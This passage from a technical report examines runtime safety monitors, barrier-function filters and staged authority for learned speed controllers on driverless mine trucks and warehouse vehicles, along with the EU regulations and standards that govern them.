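| 36 m | 0 m | −2.4 m/s² | The truck must brake firmly |

A Simplex monitor that enforced only the speed limit would not override the learned controller until 36 metres, and would then brake at the full 3 m/s².

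Barrier functions have drawbacks too. Jäger and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a valid *h* for a complicated vehicle with limited brakes and steering. The calculation may not finish in time, and near the limit the filter can switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery. Some designs instead blend the learned and fallback commands, giving the fallback more weight as the limit approaches. But if one controller steers left around a rock and the other steers right, the blended command may send the vehicle straight at it.

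### Speed caps, geofences and unfamiliar input

| Method | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed cap | Speed, everywhere or in one zone | Takes no account of today's grip or visibility |
| Geofence | Where the vehicle may go | Depends on the map and the measured position |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | When the learned controller may be in charge | Can miss errors on input that looks ordinary |
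| Control barrier function | How fast the safety margin may shrink | Needs an accurate model of the vehicle |

A fixed speed cap is the easiest of these to check. A cap of 26 km/h would be safe in all four cases in the earlier speed table, but the truck would take twice as long as necessary on a clear, dry road.

A geofence is a boundary in software that the vehicle must not cross. A vehicle that brakes only when it crosses the boundary will stop some way beyond it, so the boundary must be set far enough back to leave room to stop. A truck heading straight for an edge at 40 km/h on a wet 10% descent needs 53 metres to stop, which is more than the width of a haul road. A barrier function can let the truck drive close to the edge while travelling along it, and slow the truck early when it turns towards the edge.

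Detectors of unfamiliar input flag readings unlike those in the training data. A typical detector summarises each camera picture as a list of numbers and measures how far those numbers are from the training values. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the fallback controller takes over or the vehicle slows down. This could catch the first snow of the winter, which position and speed checks would not detect.

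The threshold is hard to set. Suppose a truck checks ten pictures a second and wrongly rejects one ordinary picture in 10,000. It will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour, and a fleet of 25 trucks will raise one every 40 seconds. Waiting for several strange pictures in a row reduces the false alarms but adds to the delay *τ*. According to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a monitor should ideally make a system safer without making it less available.

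An alarm for unfamiliar input may also go off when there is no danger, such as when a water cart has a new paint scheme, and may fail to go off when there is, such as when the system mistakes a person for dust. Slowing down is therefore a better first response to an alarm than an emergency stop, and the absence of an alarm is no reason to drive faster.

### Tests on real vehicles

The published test closest to an industrial vehicle seems to be one on a 6,000 kg skid-steer machine. The other vehicles in the table were lighter.

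| Test | Vehicle | Challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heydari Shahna and Mattila | 6,000 kg skid-steer vehicle | A 15% error added to the motor commands | The fallback took over once and kept the vehicle within its wider limits |
| Nesti and colleagues | Small rover in a corridor | A box thrown in front of it | The monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds |
| Sahin and colleagues | Full-size passenger car | A professional driver trying to leave the lane | No violations, but the filter changed 84% of commands |
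| *Safe-ROS* | Inspection robot in a laboratory | Obstacles moved from their mapped positions | The robot stopped every time |

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, trained neural networks to choose the motor speeds that would produce the requested wheel speeds. A monitor switched to a conventional controller when the wheel-speed error exceeded about 0.02 metres per second. The vehicle then used that controller for the rest of the run and kept working, but less accurately. A second layer would have shut the vehicle down if the conventional controller had failed too.

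This is useful evidence that such a switch can work on a heavy hydraulic machine. But it comes from a single disturbance, with the left wheels turning at only about 0.15 metres per second, and the monitor measured wheel speed, so it would not have stopped the machine for a person. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, a thesis of December 2025, still listed the work as unpublished.

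The rover's learned controller was trained with reinforcement learning. As an obstacle got closer, the rover's monitor capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. In another test, Nesti and colleagues doubled the controller's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover began to weave, but the caps slowed it near the walls and it finished the course. Because the wheels slid on the smooth floor, they had set the distances for slowing and stopping by experiment, and a different floor would need new ones.

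In the car test, the filter often reversed the driver's steering near the edge of the lane. Sahin and colleagues drove only on dry pavement, where the real friction coefficient was 0.92, and tried assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00. They did not test the larger errors that had caused failures in simulation. They measured the car's position at its centre of gravity, so a wheel could have crossed the line without counting as a violation.

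*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot for inspecting nuclear sites, with a separate safety system that can stop it. The tests covered stops near obstacles, and the paper leaves guarantees for the whole system to future work.

Off-road and warehouse versions are also in development. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks each planned movement for the risk of sinking or rolling over, and slows the vehicle or keeps it away from soft ground. Negri's slides, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), outline a proposed safety supervisor for mobile robots at Amazon Robotics.

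### What the limits cost

A safety filter can make a poor controller look safe. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learned driver that had not finished training hit the road boundary 72 times across four traffic scenarios without the filter and never with it. But a vehicle can also avoid every collision by hardly moving. In *Control Barrier Functions with Audio Risk Awareness for Robot Safe Navigation* (2026), Mootz and Akhavian simulated a construction robot that kept further away when it heard a jackhammer. The robot never broke a safety limit, but with one version of the filter it reached its target in only 40.2% of trials.

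Better filter design can recover some of the lost time. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares safety filters in simulated races between small cars. Two of the filters kept the car safe in about 98% of races, but the one that also took account of the car's goal allowed it to finish two laps in 97 seconds, compared with 111 seconds for the other.

A monitor can also miss a failure of the task itself. The model forklift that carried pallets to the wrong colour zone could have done so without exceeding a speed limit or approaching anyone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues for also checking whether a command still allows the vehicle to complete its mission and avoid restricted areas. In a warehouse, this could mean comparing the destination with the order before the forklift sets off.

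### If the monitor's own sensors are wrong

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor may miss the same hazards as the controller it checks. If both rely on one camera and the camera misses a person, the monitor will approve a command that drives the vehicle into that person.

The standard reply is to give the monitor its own sensors. Suppose each of two sensors misses a person once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if one miss in ten has a cause that makes both sensors miss, such as thick dust or a bank of earth, they fail together about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Two different kinds of sensor, such as radar and lidar, should share fewer causes of failure than two cameras, but neither can detect a person behind a bank of earth.

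The rover shows how easily a monitor can fall short of full independence from the controller it checks. Its monitor used only lidar, which Nesti and colleagues chose because it measures distance more reliably than a camera. But the learned controller steered by the same lidar and used the camera only to recognise a sign at the end of the corridor. A lidar fault could therefore have given both wrong readings.

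A monitor can also respond to poor sensing before the sensors miss anything. If dust cuts the range at which the lidar gets clear returns from known objects, the monitor can use the shorter range in the speed formula. This works only if the monitor can measure the lost range, so a site would need to test it with dirty lenses and in real dust.

### If the monitor steps in too often

Needless interventions can delay work and can also be dangerous, because a truck that brakes hard on a wet road may slide. The risk is greatest with a fallback controller that can only make an emergency stop.

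Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They relied on the learned controller's normal top speed of 1 metre per second to prevent side collisions. That was reasonable in the corridor, but it meant that part of the protection came from the controller the monitor was supposed to check.

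A safety filter often works better if it intervenes early and gently than if it waits until the system reaches a safety limit. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, note that one common type of filter typically acts only at the limit, and they add a setting for how strongly it responds before then. Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, use two stages on legged robots. One plans a safe path ahead, and a faster one corrects the immediate command.

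In the truck example, *γ* controls how early the filter intervenes. Halving it to 0.25 makes the filter start preventing acceleration at 84 metres instead of 60, so the truck can spread its braking over a longer distance. The truck will also slow for more objects that turn out not to matter, such as a vehicle about to leave the road.

The truck can also only intervene early if it detects the obstacle early, so with a sensor range of 50 metres it cannot respond at 84 metres. When the obstacle first appears at 50 metres, the lower value of *γ* immediately requires a deceleration of 1.7 m/s², compared with 1.0 m/s² for the higher value. To get gentler stops, a site would have to extend the detection range or slow the truck before it reaches places with a poor view.

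## How much authority should a learned controller be given?

A runtime monitor can keep a learned controller's commands within fixed limits, but the site still has to decide what the controller may do inside those limits. A controller's authority is the set of commands it may carry out without a person or another system approving them. A site can grant authority over some commands and not others. For example, it might let a loader's learned controller fill the bucket but use a written rule for steering.

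### What the site has to decide

| Choice | Cautious setting | Bold setting |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Suggest a speed | Set the speed, steering and braking |
| Zone | One inspected road | Every road on the map |
| Speed | Walking pace | The truck's rated speed |
| People nearby | Nobody | Manned vehicles and people on foot |
| Fallback | A proven controller that can take over at any moment | An emergency stop only |
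| Learning | Ends before the truck enters service | Continues while the truck works |

A site can give a learned controller different amounts of authority in different places. In an empty tunnel behind barriers, a mine might let the controller steer a loader, set its speed and move its bucket. On a haul road that light vehicles also use, the same mine might let a learned controller only suggest speeds.

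A site could also limit the controller's authority to one direction, letting it drive a truck slower than the existing software would, but never faster. This prevents the controller from speeding. Sudden braking could still cause a skid, so the site should also limit how sharply the controller slows the truck.

Continued learning is the hardest setting to justify. If 41 trucks each keep learning from their own trips, the mine soon has 41 different controllers, and nobody has tested any of them in its current form. It is much easier to keep the software fixed, retrain it away from the trucks and install the new version after testing.

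### The case for keeping learned software out of safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. That advice covers only fault correction, but the same caution can apply to any learned software that protects people.

The main argument for limiting a learned controller's authority is that its safety is hard to prove. Person detection in a warehouse truck has to reach performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by operation alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would need five years, and retraining the network would restart the count. With conventional equipment, engineers can avoid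 most of this wait by using failure data for each component and checking the code against a specification, but nobody can write an equally complete specification of what a person looks like.

A learned detector's failures can also affect a whole fleet. A worn brake usually endangers one truck, but if a network mistakes a pale coat for dust, every truck using that network may make the same mistake.

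However, learned software can affect safety even when it is excluded from safety functions. Suppose each of 25 trucks needs emergency braking once a week, and the braking function fails once in 10,000 uses. The fleet can expect a failure about once every eight years. If a learned speed controller takes blind bends faster and each truck now needs emergency braking every day, the fleet can expect a failure almost every year, even though the braking function is as reliable as before.

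The rule could also keep out a detector that would save lives. Existing detection has missed a water cart approaching from the side and has stopped trucks for tumbleweeds. If a learned detector performed better in fair tests, banning it would protect the approval process but leave people on the road less safe.

### The case for a learned controller under a monitor

Nesti and colleagues favour letting a learned controller drive under a runtime monitor. Engineers then have much less to prove, because they need to show only that the monitor will catch a dangerous speed, not that the controller will always choose a good one. Most of that evidence still holds after they retrain the controller.

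This argument is strong for limits that a simple program can check, such as limits on speed, tilt or distance from a mapped edge. It is weaker for detecting people, because if only a trained network can tell a pedestrian from dust, the monitor needs a learned part too.

One compromise is to let the learned detector stop the truck but never cancel a stop. If radar and lidar miss one person in 1,000, and the learned detector catches 90% of the people they miss, the combined system misses one in 10,000. An error by the learned detector cannot make the truck ignore something that the other sensors have found.

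The added stops still create some risk. If the detector causes one unnecessary hard stop per truck per day, a fleet of 25 trucks will make about 9,000 of them a year. If one in 1,000 ends in a slide, that adds about nine slides a year.

### The case for judging the evidence

Under the third approach, a supplier may use learned software even in a safety function if a safety case supports it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

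Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building this argument in six stages. The last column of the table illustrates the stages with a speed controller.

| AMLAS stage | What the developers have to show | Example for a speed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What the whole system must do safely, and what part the learned component plays | The truck must be able to stop before an obstacle, and the controller chooses its speed |
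| Safety requirements | What the component must achieve, in terms that a test can measure | Unsafe speeds on fewer than one trip in 10,000 |
| Data | That the examples cover the intended conditions | Recordings of wet ramps, night shifts, and full and empty trucks |
| Model learning | Why they chose this model and training method | Reasons for the size of the network and the way training penalises speeding |
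| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on data not used in training | Tests on roads and storms kept out of the training set |
| Deployment | That the component works inside the real machine | Tests of delays, sensor faults and the switch to the fallback |

AMLAS, developed at York, is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. A controller trained by trial and error also needs an argument that its reward and simulator were suitable.

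UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists subjects the case must cover but doesn't set a maximum accident rate or prescribe a design. It also requires the company to keep measuring whether the claims in the case remain true in service. For instance, if the case assumes that light vehicles rarely enter a road, the company should count how often they do.

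The advantage of this approach is that the assessment of a component depends on the evidence for it, whatever technology it uses. The approach can also support a narrow claim, such as adequate detection of people on a dry, level road in daylight, without supporting use in snow.

A company can write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe machine. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. A supplier of driverless trucks could easily make the same assumption after years without a serious accident. Someone with no stake in the sale should therefore review the case and look for evidence against it.

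A sensible policy would combine parts of all three approaches. Learned software could choose commands whose worst effects a monitor can contain, and could order extra stops. It should not be able to cancel a stop, restart a truck or change its own limits without much stronger evidence, such as the 30,000 or so separate examples needed before a truck could ignore tumbleweeds.

### Learned safety functions in European law

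The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, allows learned safety functions but subjects them to stricter approval. Part A of its Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also lists machines with such systems built in, though for these machines only the learned safety system needs the stricter approval.

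Manufacturers of Part A products must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Part B includes person detectors and logic units that perform safety functions. Manufacturers can declare the compliance of Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised (officially recognised European) standards that cover all the requirements. A hand-written runtime monitor may count as a logic unit, so the law could make it easier to approve a learned controller supervised by a conventional monitor than to approve a learned monitor.

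The regulation also limits what a self-evolving machine may do:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard.
- The control system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the law requires to be kept for one year.
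- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves.

The second rule allows some learning in service. In theory, a truck could keep adjusting its speed to save fuel if no possible adjustment was dangerous. But someone would have to show that in advance, and a speed limit that learning cannot change is the most practical way to do so.

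### What counts as "self-evolving"?

Most learned controllers stop learning before they enter service, so it matters whether the law treats a fixed network as self-evolving. *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), a set of answers from the European standards body CEN, says a system should count as self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react, though the classification matters only for safety functions. This was a reply to a participant in a webinar on the new rules, who argued that the term means a machine that keeps changing.

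Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* also holds that a network with fixed settings may qualify if training has taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification services, so it benefits from a broad definition. However, the broad definition fits the safety problem better, because a fixed network can still react badly to a scene it wasn't trained on.

Neither reading is binding. As CEN explains, national market surveillance authorities decide first, and the EU Court of Justice can settle disputes. A Commission guide should help, though it will not be legally binding either. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from the software company IBF Solutions last updated on 11 November 2026, the drafting group had not fully approved the guide's text on AI safety functions, and the section on autonomous mobile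 machines was unfinished.

Industry associations want independent assessment of AI safety functions postponed until at least 24 months after the guide covers the subject. If the guide first covered it in January 2027, assessments would start in January 2029 at the earliest. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposes any delay. It argues that the regulation is already clear and that notified bodies can qualify without harmonised standards. They could, for instance, show that their staff are competent and try out their procedures on test models.

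The unions are right that a delay tied to an unfinished guide could last for years, but the disagreement over fixed networks shows that the regulation is less clear than they claim. The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing its reading of "self-evolving" before the rest of the guide.

### How the 2026 amendment changes the AI Act's role

The EU's AI Act was originally due to apply to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this from 27 July 2026, and only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes the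 Machinery Regulation as the new primary framework for AI safety functions in machines.

The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change concerning because AI performs a growing number of functions that protect workers. The amendment requires protection consistent with the AI Act, so safety need not fall. But the Commission has yet to write the requirements, and manufacturers may have to comply with the Machinery Regulation without them for up to 18 months after January 2027. The duty to involve a notified body applies during that time, because the amendment did not grant the postponement industry wanted.

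The amendment also redefines "safety component", a term that helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now qualifies as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union explains that a system meant solely to improve performance does not perform a safety function.

A learned speed controller can endanger people by sending a truck too fast into a bend, even if its supplier describes it as a tool for saving fuel. If an independent monitor reliably prevents this, the supplier has a better argument that a failure of the controller alone is not dangerous. Courts have not yet tested this reasoning.

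EU countries may also allow trials of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, but they must first adopt a framework for the trials and notify the Commission. Such trials could help with staged introduction, since a manufacturer needs results from real sites to build a convincing case.

### Unfinished technical standards

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), discusses using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. The report offers advice and does not set requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out in its guide, *ISO/IEC TR 5469*.

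Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to go further by setting requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, says these will cover the same three uses and work alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's project entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, shows that Part 3, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is complete, a mine can ask a supplier to follow TR 5469, but it should also ask for the test results, because following its advice proves little by itself.

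### Do closed sites justify more authority?

The argument for giving learned controllers more authority on closed sites is that the operator can keep strangers out, train everyone who enters, lower speeds and stop the fleet. Suppose a haul truck meets 10 people a day and a driverless car in a city meets 1,000. If both make a dangerous mistake in one of every million encounters, the truck will make a hundredth as many dangerous mistakes each day.

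But fewer encounters also provide less evidence. To show an error rate below one in a million, a fleet needs about three million encounters without an error. Twenty-five cars would reach that total in 120 days, while 25 haul trucks would need about 33 years. A closed site can make up part of the difference with staged tests, but those include only situations that people anticipated.

Errors can also be more severe. A 500-tonne truck at 40 km/h has about 53 times the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car at 100 km/h. A single order can stop the fleet, but stopping is not always safe, especially on a wet ramp.

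Mine roads also change faster than most public roads. A controller trained on a ramp may have to handle a new gradient, different rock or deeper ruts a month later. Retraining can account for some of these changes, but each new version of the controller needs testing.

Workers also adapt to the trucks. Drivers who see the same trucks every day learn when the trucks normally slow down, and may start to rely on it. Suppose a truck has always begun braking 60 metres before a junction, and a new version waits until 40 metres. Both versions may stop safely, but the driver of a light vehicle who expects the earlier braking could decide that the truck hasn't detected them and swerve. On a public road, fewer people would have learned how one particular system behaves.

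The closed-site argument is therefore strongest where a site keeps people out completely. In an underground loading area with working barriers, a bad command will usually damage a wall or a machine, so the mine can reasonably give a learned controller wide authority. The argument is much weaker on a haul road with water carts, graders and repair crews, even if a fence surrounds the whole mine.

A site can also change the controller's authority during a shift. When a manned vehicle enters a road, the control system could return the trucks on that road to the existing controller. The trucks would still need their ordinary obstacle detection to detect anyone without site-awareness equipment.

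### An example: a learned speed controller on a haul truck

A mine might have 25 driverless trucks whose software follows speed limits on a map. A supplier might offer a learned controller that instead chooses a speed based on the load, the slope, the ruts and any wheel slip. Steering, obstacle detection and emergency braking would stay as they are, and an independent monitor would cap the speed.

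In this example, the rules to start small and manage each change come from the Western Australian code, the rule to define the task and movement space comes from EU law, and the use of a separate monitor comes from the Simplex research. The five stages, their tests and all the figures are illustrations, not requirements from a regulator or standard.

| Stage | What the learned controller may do | Evidence for promotion | Trigger for demotion |
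|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Calculate speeds that the truck ignores | An explanation for every speed above the monitor's limit, in dry and wet conditions | Repeated unexplained speeds, which send it back to the supplier |
| Advice | Suggest lower limits to a supervisor | Useful warnings on wet days, and supervisors who reject bad suggestions | Supervisors who accept bad suggestions without checking |
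| Slowing only | Drive slower than the existing controller on one road | No slides linked to its braking, and reliable switches to the existing controller | A slide or a failed switch |
| Limited speeding up | Exceed the existing controller's speed by up to 5 km/h on a dry road with no manned vehicles | Few interventions by the monitor, and passes in staged tests | A clear rise in interventions, or any breach of the monitor's limit |
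| Wider use | Do the same on more roads, at night or in rain | Separate tests for each new road and condition | Any earlier trigger, or a change to the trucks or roads that the tests did not cover |

During **silent running**, the learned controller receives the same data as the existing one, and the mine compares their speeds. Six trucks making two trips an hour for 500 hours each complete 6,000 trips. Even if the learned controller never outputs a speed above the monitor's limit on those trips, it could still do so on as many as about one trip in 2,000. At that rate, it would happen more than once every two days across the full fleet's 1,200 daily trips, so the monitor remains necessary.

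Silent running also cannot show the effects of the controller's choices. If the controller would have entered a bend at 45 km/h but the truck entered at 35, the records do not show whether the controller would have slowed the truck in time. The mine can replay the trip in a simulator, but checking the simulator requires a real test.

If a learned controller only gives advice, a supervisor has to approve each suggestion, and no supervisor can approve a truck's speed from second to second. Even if each truck made only two suggestions an hour, 25 trucks would send one every 72 seconds. The controller should instead suggest a speed limit for a whole stretch of road when conditions change, such as 20 km/h on a ramp after rain.

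This stage tests the supervisors as well as the software. During simulator sessions, trainers can include some bad suggestions, such as raising the speed limit on a flooded road. If supervisors accept them, their approval is not a safeguard, and the mine should not count it as evidence that the controller is ready.

In the **slowing-only** stage, the controller begins to affect the truck, but it can only reduce speed, and only gently. Its braking is limited to 0.5 m/s², so the truck needs about 11 seconds and 93 metres to slow from 40 to 20 km/h. The controller therefore has to detect a bad stretch well before the truck reaches it. Emergency braking has no such limit because a separate safety system controls it.

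Before letting the controller raise speeds within a limit, the mine should check whether higher speeds are worthwhile. Going from 35 to 40 km/h over three kilometres saves 39 seconds, or about 2% of a 30-minute cycle. On the wet 10% descent used earlier, it lengthens the stopping distance from 42 to 53 metres. The time saved is too small to justify the longer stopping distance, so the controller should get this authority only on dry, fairly level roads, if at all.

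The mine should extend the controller's use by one major condition at a time, because success on one road does not show that the controller can handle another. For example, it should try a familiar road at night before trying a new road at night. If it changes the road and the time of day together and the monitor starts to intervene more often, staff will not know which change was responsible.

### When to take authority away

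Events that justify immediate demotion include a failure of the monitor, a slide the controller may have caused, and a truck outside its permitted area. Anyone supervising the shift should be able to order the demotion without first proving the controller was at fault. Promotion can wait for a meeting that includes safety staff and people who work on the road.

Gradual changes need a threshold for action. If the monitor normally intervenes four times a week and the interventions are independent, chance alone would produce at least eight in about one week in 20, and at least ten in about one week in 120. A mine might therefore investigate at eight and reduce the controller's authority at ten. Real interventions will cluster in bad weather, so the mine should also compare wet weeks with other wet weeks.

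Demotion works only if the existing controller is still fit to take over. Staff have to keep updating its map and speed limits even if it hasn't driven for months. They should also practise the switch while trucks are moving, because a truck travelling at 40 km/h may be handed to a controller with a target speed of 30. If that controller brakes hard, the switch could make the truck slide, which it was meant to prevent.

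### Returning after retraining

A retrained controller should return to silent running, even if the previous version had reached wider use. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends that mines seek advice if system components are modified after commissioning, and retraining seems to count as such a modification. The return to silent running is part of the illustration, and the department does not specify it.

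The new version can often move through the stages faster because earlier tests of unchanged parts still count. After comparing it with the old version scene by scene, the mine can install it on one or two trucks before updating the rest.

If the supplier retrained the controller in response to an accident, success on a recording of that accident proves little, because the recording may have been in the training data. The mine needs to test the controller on new variations of the accident, such as the same junction with a different vehicle, approach angle and road surface.

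The mine also needs a complete record of which version each truck ran and when. EU law requires control systems to be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A learned speed controller may not count as safety software, but the mine should log it the same way.

These rules limit how often a supplier can usefully retrain the controller. If a new version needs three months to pass from silent running to limited speeding up, monthly updates would keep the trucks in the early stages indefinitely. The mine would do better to combine several improvements in one update, unless the current version has a fault that makes it unsafe. In that case, the trucks can go back to the existing controller while the supplier fixes the fault.
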